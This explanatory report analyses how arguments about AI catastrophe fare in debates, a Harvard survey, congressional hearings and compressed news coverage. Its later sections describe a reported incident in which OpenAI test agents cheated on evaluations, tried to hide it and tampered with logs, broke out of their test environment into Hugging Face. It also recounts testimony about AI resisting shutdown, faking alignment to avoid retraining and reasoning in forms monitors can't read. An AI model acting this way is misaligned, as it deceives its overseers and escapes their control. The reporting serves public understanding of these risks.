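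The researchers treated the 20 words that most distinguished each team's opening speeches as its talking points and tracked them through the debate. Once the discussion began, both teams used fewer of their own talking points and more of the other side's. The winners reduced their use of their own slightly more than the losers did, though that difference could be chance.

The result was clearer for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other then used at least twice. Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did, usually to attack them. Three people checked 50 of these cases by hand and found that the opponents had challenged the point in 26, supported it in 7, and used the same word for a different idea in 13.

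A model built on these patterns predicted the winner 63 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based on laughter and applause were right 60% of the time, and the amount each side talked didn't help predict the winner. Engaging with an opponent therefore seems to help a side win, but the measure counts shared words, not the quality of the reply. LeCun's reply to Bengio about domination would count as engagement, though it answered a claim that Bengio's argument didn't depend on.

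*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) tested whether arguments matter apart from delivery, using 118 debates from the same series, including nearly all of the earlier ones. It gives the example of the death penalty, where raising the execution of innocent people helps abolitionists however they phrase it. A model inferred which topics were strong for each side and combined that with features of style, such as questions, numbers and pronouns. It picked the winner 74% of the time, compared with 66% using style alone. People who rated the topics without knowing the results also judged 44% of the winners' topics to be strong, against 30% of the losers'.

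This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that debates reward substance. But a "strong" topic in this research is one that helps a side persuade an audience, which it might do because it is true, vivid or already familiar. Von Wendt, who supported the motion and admitted to being heavily biased, thought familiarity had helped LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto, because everyone has heard that people always fear new technology, while few have heard why a machine might want to survive. No one tested that explanation, and one commenter reported the opposite effect. This commenter moved towards Bengio despite thinking LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, because they had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with.

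Wang and colleagues also caution that these debates are more tightly run than most public arguments and have better-educated speakers and audiences. On a podcast, or at a hearing where the witnesses can't question one another, a speaker has less chance to win by taking up an opponent's point.

### One speaker and a survey at Harvard

A live event doesn't need a motion. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) defended the case for doom against a series of challengers from the audience at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026. Shapira split the case into three claims: superintelligence is coming soon, people won't align the first such systems, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. This avoids one fault of the Toronto motion, because each challenger had to say which claim was wrong. The audience voted only on when to bring in the next challenger. Such a vote measures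 when people have heard enough from a speaker, which may have little to do with whom they believe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes much closer to measuring belief. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better placed to grasp human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

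By then it was harder to argue, as Mitchell had, that superhuman AI was far off. Kestin and Soares mention that AI systems became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected. LeCun's argument that engineers could make superhuman AI safe does not depend on how soon it arrives.

The audience answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. About 180 people attended, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match 89 people across both. This matching, which the Munk vote lacked, excludes people who answered only one survey, so a change in who responded can't be mistaken for a change of mind.

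For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the respondents, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not change. This means 39% of the sample changed their answer, and the net upward movement was 26% of the sample.

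| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before and who, judging by the totals, moved up. "Unchanged" means only that someone stayed within the same range. A person who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged, while one who went from 59% to 61% counts as having risen by 20 points.

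The less people knew beforehand, the more they tended to move towards the speaker's view. The groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers' shift wasn't just a result of starting lower, and they ended with higher estimates than the experts. The fall among the experts, who had rated their own expertise, depends on two people out of ten and could easily be chance.

The newcomers may have shifted because they met a good argument for the first time, or because they had few objections of their own and followed the person on stage. An equally capable speaker on the other side might have moved them down by as much. Kestin put objections to the author as a moderator, but didn't argue for a conclusion as LeCun and Mitchell did. At least one survey experiment has gone further by showing people counterarguments as well as arguments.

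The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but someone won over by a fluent speaker would probably feel more confident too.

Soares was therefore measuring the effect of his own talk, which is a reason for caution, though the paper acknowledges the main weaknesses. People who had just heard a case for danger may have felt some pressure to rate the danger higher, even anonymously. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The second survey came straight after the event, so the study can't show whether the shift lasted a week.

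The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. That left little room for agreement to grow, and it rose to 96%. The change is clearer in the share who strongly agreed, which rose from 73% to 85%.

The 56.9% has to be read with the wording of the main question in mind. People had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe under that condition, not overall. For example, someone might put the chance at 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and think the two equally likely. That person's overall estimate would be 40%, but they should answer the Harvard question with 70%.

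## What do lawmakers hear in testimony, and what do they do with it?

Unlike the audiences in Toronto and at Harvard, who could only give an opinion, members of Congress can turn what they hear into law, so a few minutes of testimony could matter more than a four-hour podcast. They also decide who testifies, what the questions are about and how long anyone may speak.

### How a hearing works

House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI set the outline of a hearing, and each committee adds rules of its own. The usual order is as follows:

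1. The committee's chair chooses the subject and most of the witnesses, and normally gives a week's public notice. The minority party can insist on calling its own witnesses on at least one day, though the two sides usually agree on a list beforehand.
2. Each witness submits written testimony. The Senate rule requires it at least a day ahead.
3. The chair and the most senior member of the minority make opening statements. Some committees then swear the witnesses in.
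4. Each witness gives an oral statement, usually of about five minutes.
5. Members ask questions in turn. The House rule gives every member five minutes with a witness before anyone gets a second turn, and Senate committees set their own limits. The time usually covers question and answer together, so a member who talks for four minutes leaves the witness one.
6. Members can send more questions in writing afterwards. Congress calls these questions for the record, and the answers usually appear in the printed transcript, often months later.

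A witness's oral statement can leave out much of their written testimony. Gregory Allen, from the think tank CSIS, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 19 September 2023. His oral statement takes up about two pages in the official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), and his written testimony takes up ten.

The members asked about their own concerns. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation had come with six proposals for controlling powerful AI and dangerous genetic material. Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, led a committee that had worked on the opioid crisis, so she asked him whether criminals could use AI to design new variants of fentanyl. He answered that he had only "adjacent knowledge" of drugs.

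Two witnesses disagreed about AI's role in biological attacks. Alstott said that existing AI could already help terrorists plan one, and that later systems might let one person kill millions. Dewey Murdick, who ran a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said that the necessary information was already very easy to get, so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably mattered more. In a debate, one of them would have had to answer the other. But Hassan put her first question about biological weapons only to Alstott, who repeated his view.

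Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said he understood "about half" of the recommendations, then wondered whether that was an overstatement. He thought it unrealistic to expect senators to draft a bill about safeguards they didn't understand. He still asked who in government should be in charge. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, as the transport department does with self-driving cars, but that none had clear authority to stop an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed.

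### Who gets called

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) is the largest study of congressional witnesses and covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. It found that some kinds of witness provide more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they choose. Because of this selection, even a hearing where every witness is an expert does not provide a fair sample of expert opinion.

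Members also use hearings to address voters. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park measured how much House members used hearings between 1997 and 2016 to send political messages instead of gathering information. They did so more when they had less power to legislate, for example when the other party held both Congress and the presidency. Park argues that members who can't pass laws try to win support with speeches.

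Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six sessions on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then grouped passages, mostly about three lines long, into themes, looking for ideas about AI that the speakers shared.

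Three ideas prevailed. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that existing systems could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, included curing cancer in a list of "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach found that senators often repeated the industry's hopes as fact.

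The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third idea, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are advancing the country's values and need light regulation to stay ahead of China.

The idea that AI is unstoppable matters most to the argument about catastrophe because it resembles step 4 of the case, that competition pushes developers to go ahead anyway. People who fear a catastrophe see that pressure as a reason for governments to step in, but Blumenthal used it to rule out one remedy, a six-month pause. He told a panel that included two signatories of the letter calling for the pause that it wasn't going to happen because the industry was in a gold rush.

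Leach's evidence doesn't fully support her conclusion that industry shaped the senators' views. She gives examples of each idea but doesn't count how often it came up, and senators sometimes voiced an idea before the industry witness did. Booker talked about the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally. Her text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her list has 21 witnesses. It labels eight of them only as tech industry. The total rises to 11 with people she also places in research or academia, such as Yoshua Bengio, and to 13 with former employees. The industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, and the higher figure includes people who came to warn about the companies' products.

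Leach also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, as an example of talk about benefits. Leach's study is about how caveats get lost, but it omits Russell's next point, that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that such machines would take control.

### Ten weeks in 2023

In a well-known exchange at the first of those hearings, on 16 May 2023, Blumenthal read aloud a sentence Altman had written years earlier, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." He said that jobs were his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was.

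Altman expected a significant effect on jobs that would be hard to predict, described GPT-4 as a tool that does tasks rather than whole jobs, and thought future jobs would be better. Nothing he said was false, but the discussion had moved from human survival, the subject of the original sentence, to employment. Blumenthal had offered this milder reading, and Altman, whose company had a product to sell, had no reason to reject it.

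Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of claims about superintelligence, said during his own answer that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He still didn't mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement warning of it.

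When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Blumenthal brought up extinction himself. He said the word he had heard most from the public since the previous hearing was "scary". The three new witnesses were Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio said that human-level AI might be only a few years away and could cause severe harm, either through misuse or by developing strategies that conflicted with human values. Russell explained that a system can do damage by pursuing an objective its makers specified badly, as King Midas did with his wish for gold. He added that with language models, "we don't even know what their objectives are".

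Amodei's written testimony covered three kinds of risk: immediate ones such as bias, medium-term ones such as biological weapons, and the long-term possibility that autonomous models might threaten humanity. In his oral statement he said he would concentrate on the medium term, and he warned that within two or three years AI might give many more people the knowledge to carry out a large biological attack. Anyone who heard only his opening would have thought Anthropic was mainly worried about terrorists. He returned to autonomous models when Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, and said the danger from them was further off but perhaps not by much.

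Blumenthal had plainly read the written testimony, but he changed two of its points when he restated them. He described an AI that was "in effect programmed to resist any turning off", whereas the argument is that an AI would resist being turned off as a means to its ends, without anyone needing to program it to. He also told the witnesses they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio corrected him, saying it could take a couple of decades.

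Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, turned to Amodei's first recommendation, which was to secure the supply of AI chips. He asked where the chips are made and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. These were reasonable questions, but they were about who controls AI, while the case for catastrophe is about whether anyone can control it.

In his reply on countermeasures, Bengio estimated that regulation and liability could cut the chance of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". That is a very strong argument for passing laws, but it is hard to use without an estimate of the current chance. A hundredfold cut would lower a 10% chance by 9.9 percentage points, but a 0.1% chance by less than 0.1 points.

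The change between the two hearings may reflect different witnesses as well as growing alarm in Congress. The chair and general subject were the same, but in May two of the three witnesses represented companies that sell AI, while in July two of the three were professors who had signed the letter calling for a pause. The one-sentence statement had also come out between the hearings, which made it easier for a senator to say "extinction" in public.

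### From "lock out all AI regulations" to "our own destruction"

That attention had faded by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate. The discussion was almost entirely about whether to "lock out all AI regulations", according to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* by thezvi, a commentator who fears a catastrophe. The writer saw no sign that anyone in the room, including Altman, regarded AI as more than a very important tool.

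By the spring of 2026 some members were asking about catastrophe unprompted. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee met executives and academics at a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing. Most of the concerns in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, are about subjects other than catastrophe. One member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, another about AI-made pornography, and a third about AI that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

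Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also urged the government to pay for safety research, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to deal with the national security risks. The report gives no reasons for Atkinson's answer and includes no other direct answer to Crane's question.

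Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders held an event entirely about the danger. It took place on the evening of 29 April and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders is the senior minority member of the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee (HELP), but this was not a HELP hearing. He convened the panel and chose the speakers himself, so no other party had a right to add a witness. Sanders sat with the minority while Republicans held Congress and the White House, the position in which Park found House members most inclined to send messages, though this has no bearing on whether he was right.

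Sanders opened with a speech made up largely of other people's warnings, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had spoken in the Senate a few days before, then Bengio, Hinton and the one-sentence statement. His first question was whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI "wipes out humanity" at 10 to 20%.

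Max Tegmark, who had argued for the motion in Toronto, said that Hinton was "sugarcoating it". He put the risk of ending "civilization as we know it" well above 20% if people went ahead with completely unregulated AI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the risk above 50% "if we don't do anything". Neither estimate contradicted Hinton's, because both added a condition and Tegmark's was also for a different event.

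Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe. But he spent most of his time on the danger of people misunderstanding today's systems, which process information but, in his view, don't really understand anything. Sanders asked if his concern was that the technology "could escape us with calamitous impacts." "Yeah, that is what I said," Zeng replied. Sanders had turned a fear of misplaced trust into a fear of escape, as Blumenthal had turned another witness's fear of extinction into a fear about jobs. Both chairs restated the (testimony) in terms of what they cared about themselves, and both witnesses went along with it.

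The fourth speaker, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was not asked about Hinton's estimate. Sanders asked him whether countries were cooperating well enough, and he said they were not, partly because AI's risks are so uncertain. Broadband Breakfast nevertheless reported that all four panellists agreed the warnings were not overstated.

The panel did explain the argument better than many interviews. When Sanders asked how AI could escape human control, Krueger covered steps 2 and 3 in about a minute, including why a misaligned system would resist being shut down. Hinton never gave that reason in his ninety-minute interview with Bartlett. But nobody on the panel argued the other side, as LeCun and Mitchell had in Toronto.

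Critics afterwards focused mostly on the guests from China. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard. Neither objection bears on whether Krueger was right about shutdown.

### Behind closed doors

Some of what lawmakers know about AI comes from meetings that the public can't watch. In September 2023 the Senate held a closed forum with leading figures from the technology industry. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, criticised the limits on who could take part. One claim from the forum became public within a week, when Hassan told Alstott at the hearing on 19 September that a researcher at the forum had got Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon, with $800 and a few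 hours of work. Viewers of the hearing didn't hear the evidence for this claim or any reply Meta might have made.

Sanders organised another closed meeting for 16 September 2026, this time for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed three speakers for the hour: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

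Little of what happened in the closed session has become public. On his way out, Hinton warned that Congress had "a year, maybe" to set limits, as Fourlis (2026) reported in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, an article in Greek. According to a machine-generated summary attached to the article, Hinton proposed a law requiring off switches in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected that it might hold back innovation. If the summary is right, the senators heard the kind of disagreement that Sanders's public panel lacked.

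In a closed session, a senator can admit to being confused without ending up in a clip, and an expert can describe a security flaw without publishing it. Members also have less reason to make speeches without cameras present. But a public hearing leaves a transcript and written testimony, so readers can see where Blumenthal changed the subject or how Bengio corrected him. Nobody outside the briefing can check whether "a year, maybe" came with reasons, or whether anyone challenged it.

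### What moved Congress in September 2026?

By 4 September 2026, Congress had been hearing about the risk of extinction from AI for more than three years, but it still had no law to prevent it. That day, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described lawmakers as preoccupied with other matters, although the Hugging Face attack had been public since July. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

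A week later, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). In between, Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and colleagues who still worked there had backed his warning. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). That phrase can also cover lesser risks. Hassan had used it in 2023 for AI that helps terrorists make weapons, which need not threaten humanity as a whole.

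The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually hurt their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn a lot about AI when the committee could do that work for them. Romney had raised much the same problem of expertise three years earlier.

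The push for legislation soon ran short of time and of support from party leaders. The House had four working days left before the November elections. Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had run the 2023 hearings together, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By 29 September the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). That day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, appeared with President Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

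Testimony can't have been the main cause of the September alarm, because the hearings came too early and the private briefing came too late. Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), five days before Coxon resigned and almost two weeks before Hinton spoke to the senators, so neither event prompted it. In a letter to company heads on 10 August, Sanders (2026) had cited two recent events, OpenAI's loss of control of a model and the first use of AI to create new viruses.

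The Hugging Face attack is a better candidate. It gave lawmakers an actual case of AI agents acting outside their makers' control, whereas the witnesses in 2023 had only forecasts. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the attention in Congress to such attacks. But Irwin found Congress quiet about six weeks after the incident, so it was not enough by itself. The resignation came when reporters were already covering runaway agents and members were about to return to Washington. All of these probably contributed, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

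A lawmaker who votes to restrict AI hasn't necessarily accepted any of the five steps, because a member who is angry about jobs or data centres may support the same bill as one who fears extinction. At his April panel, Sanders talked about lost jobs, children's mental health, privacy and elections before he came to loss of control. The AI-related measure that Johnson did schedule in September was a narrow bill on data centres. When AI shares fell in November, one of investors' worries was that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

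### From testimony to bills

Testimony may have influenced what lawmakers propose more than when they act. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, set out the most drastic plan on 23 September. Their bill would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Three other proposals stop short of a ban: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The AI policy newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in some ways, since it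 would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Much of this was already on the table in July 2023.

| Idea | At the hearing of July 2023 | In Congress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Amodei wanted outside and government experts to test models before release | All three proposals set up evaluations |
| Permission | Bengio wanted developers to need a licence | The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release |
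| Power to stop a system | Russell wanted companies to withdraw systems that break the rules | All three would let the government block dangerous models |
| Liability | Bengio wanted developers to pay for harm | The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against other people |
| Off switch | Russell wanted one that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself | Lieu's bill would require a switch that people can activate |

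The resemblance doesn't prove that the witnesses were the source. Blumenthal opened that hearing with his own list, which already included licensing and independent testing, and governments have long regulated medicines and aircraft in similar ways. But Russell described an AI breaking into other computers three years before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and by then anyone who had followed the hearings was familiar with the remedy.

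None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Many Democrats had said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. The year that Hinton gave Congress ends in September 2027.

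## Which claims survive when the argument is shortened?

Most people who learn what a witness said at a hearing get only a headline or a sentence or two from a news report. Compression, meaning cutting an argument down to fit a shorter format, removes some kinds of claim much more readily than others. Daniel Kokotajlo is a useful example because he has made much the same case at several lengths.

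### Kokotajlo from 24 pages to a headline

Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI. He resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and he now leads a small research group, the AI Futures Project. Douthat's interview with him, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), fills 24 pages of transcript. Sixteen months later, on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo had five minutes to speak before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. The text of that talk, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), is about 930 words long.

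*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) introduced him in one sentence. On 5 October he testified again, this time under subpoena, to the New York City Council. Fortune covered that session in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), under a headline that also quotes his phrase "duct tape that will fall off later".

The table is this report's own comparison. It leaves out the longer written testimony Kokotajlo submitted to the Senate, and its last two columns come from different hearings.

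| | Interview | Senate statement | Liu's sentence | Fortune's headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is likely | Explained: AI takes over coding, then AI research, then everything else | Stated: AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies, which plan to automate the research too | Assumed | Missing |
| Its goals are hard to set and check | Explained: nobody writes the goals in, and training favours whatever scores well | Stated, with three reasons why checking will get harder | Hinted at, as less human supervision | Hinted at, as duct tape |
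| It would have reason to resist correction | Explained: it plays along so that its makers won't retrain it | Missing: AIs hide things, for no given reason | Missing | Missing |
| Competition pushes developers on | Explained: the US and China race each other | Stated: Anthropic and OpenAI race each other | Missing | Missing |
| The result could be irreversible | Told as a story: the AIs wait until they have enough power, then kill everyone | Hinted at: people "may not notice until it is too late" | Missing | Loss of control, in another witness's words |
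| Caveats | Many, including "I might be wrong about all this stuff" | A few, such as "I personally would guess" | "Could" | "May be" |
| Forecast | Probably 2028, not 2027 | A 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Missing | None of his own |
| Proposals | Democratic control of AI, in general terms | More openness, and less computing power for automating AI research | Missing | Missing |

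Kokotajlo told Douthat that an AI with the wrong goals learns to play along, because otherwise its makers would retrain it and it would never get what it wants. In his statement, he told the senators that AIs sometimes pursue the wrong goals and might hide the evidence, but he left out why they would do so. The explanation takes one sentence, so lack of time can't fully account for the omission.

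The statement doesn't mention extinction either. Kokotajlo had agreed with Douthat that the AIs kill everyone in the bad ending of *AI 2027*, but he told the senators only that putting AIs in charge of AI research was "a recipe for disaster".

His shorter Senate testimony was more specific about remedies, though. Douthat asked him what the purpose of humanity would be and how he would educate his children, and the closest he came to a policy was saying that Congress, at least, should be able to see what the AIs are doing. In the Senate, he proposed opening up the companies, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also proposed cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from about half to around 10%.

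Which claims survive therefore depends on the format's purpose as well as its length. The attack on Hugging Face happened between the interview and the statement, so some of the differences between them have nothing to do with shortening.

A headline can leave out caveats that appear in the article. The *New York Times* titled the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although Kokotajlo says near the start that his guess has moved to 2028. He later told Lawfare that at each point in *AI 2027* the authors wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next. A story written this way can be their best guess and still be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten turning points, each with an 80% chance of going as written, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

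### Seven words about duct tape

Kokotajlo's main worry in the Senate was that a company would believe it had fixed a misaligned system when it had only applied duct tape. He then gave three reasons why people will find it harder to notice such a mistake:

1. AI systems increasingly know when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon be almost no guide to their behaviour elsewhere.
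2. Developers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out on the way to an answer. He thinks this is coming to an end.
3. AI systems are becoming better than people at hacking, so a misaligned one might succeed in covering up the evidence.

He had made the same point to Douthat in 2025 without the duct tape metaphor, when he wondered whether the companies' fixes would "temporarily patch or cover up the problem". In New York he repeated the Senate version almost word for word. Gioino also quotes him there as saying that the ability to notice misalignment is poor and will get much worse, but the passage then moves to the duct tape and omits all three reasons.

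Lack of time explains part of this. In *Sound Bite News* (1992), the media scholar Daniel Hallin measured how long American network news let presidential candidates speak without interruption. The average fell from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. Kokotajlo's 930 words in five minutes average about three words a second. At that speed his three reasons take about 44 seconds, about the length of an average clip in 1968. In nine seconds he could say 28 words, enough for only the end of the duct tape sentence, the 21 words from "mistakenly thinking" onwards.

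Hallin studied election broadcasts from before the web, whereas today's reader can often click through to the whole statement. His figures show how little fits into a clip, but not why a reporter chooses one line over another.

Several things probably helped the duct tape line survive, though nobody has tested this. Readers know what duct tape does, and the phrase makes sense without the sentences around it. To use the three reasons, a reporter would have had to explain what a chain of thought is and why a model might behave differently in a test. Kokotajlo also compared METR's position to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. That comparison is at least as vivid, but it means little to a reader who hasn't heard about the six days at OpenAI, and neither Liu's sentence nor Fortune's headline includes it. Kokotajlo also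 helped the duct tape line survive by using it twice in five days.

The image partly works against his argument. When the tape falls off a leaking pipe, the owner sees the water and tapes it up again. Kokotajlo gave three reasons to think that nobody would notice the failure. Someone who read only the headline could conclude that AI companies do sloppy repairs and will have to redo them, which is a much smaller problem than the one he described.

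Other witnesses gave Liu's readers facts that support Kokotajlo's argument, but not the argument itself. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Liu reported the exchange and Hobbhahn's explanation that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. This is Kokotajlo's second reason, but readers got it as a short, memorable answer. Readers also got something close to his third reason in an anecdote from METR's president, Chris Painter, about AI agents that had tried to interfere with logs.

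### One attack, several lessons

The anecdote came from the Hugging Face attack, the hearing's main example. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 eventually took part in breaking into Hugging Face. He called the break-in an offshoot of something more ambitious, since the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating.

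Speakers used the attack to support different conclusions. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems do, and Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) led with that demand. Hobbhahn called such incidents "our warning shots". Kokotajlo stressed that the agents had done reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) cited the attack as a reason for an off switch. An OpenAI spokesperson presented it to CyberScoop as a shared problem, calling it a warning about capable AI "across the industry".

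An incident survives shortening well because a speaker can refer to it in two words and nobody has to argue that it happened. People dispute what it is evidence of, and a short report has little room for that. The attack is strong evidence that developers can fail to set a system's goals and fail to notice for days. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over people, because these agents were trying to do well on a test. Someone who fears a catastrophe would reply that hiding misconduct to protect a goal is what step 3 predicts, on a small scale. A sceptic could answer that cheating on a test is a long way from taking over the world. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs titled its hearing *Rogue AI* (2026), a phrase that does not settle the disagreement.

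### Jacob Coxon resigns

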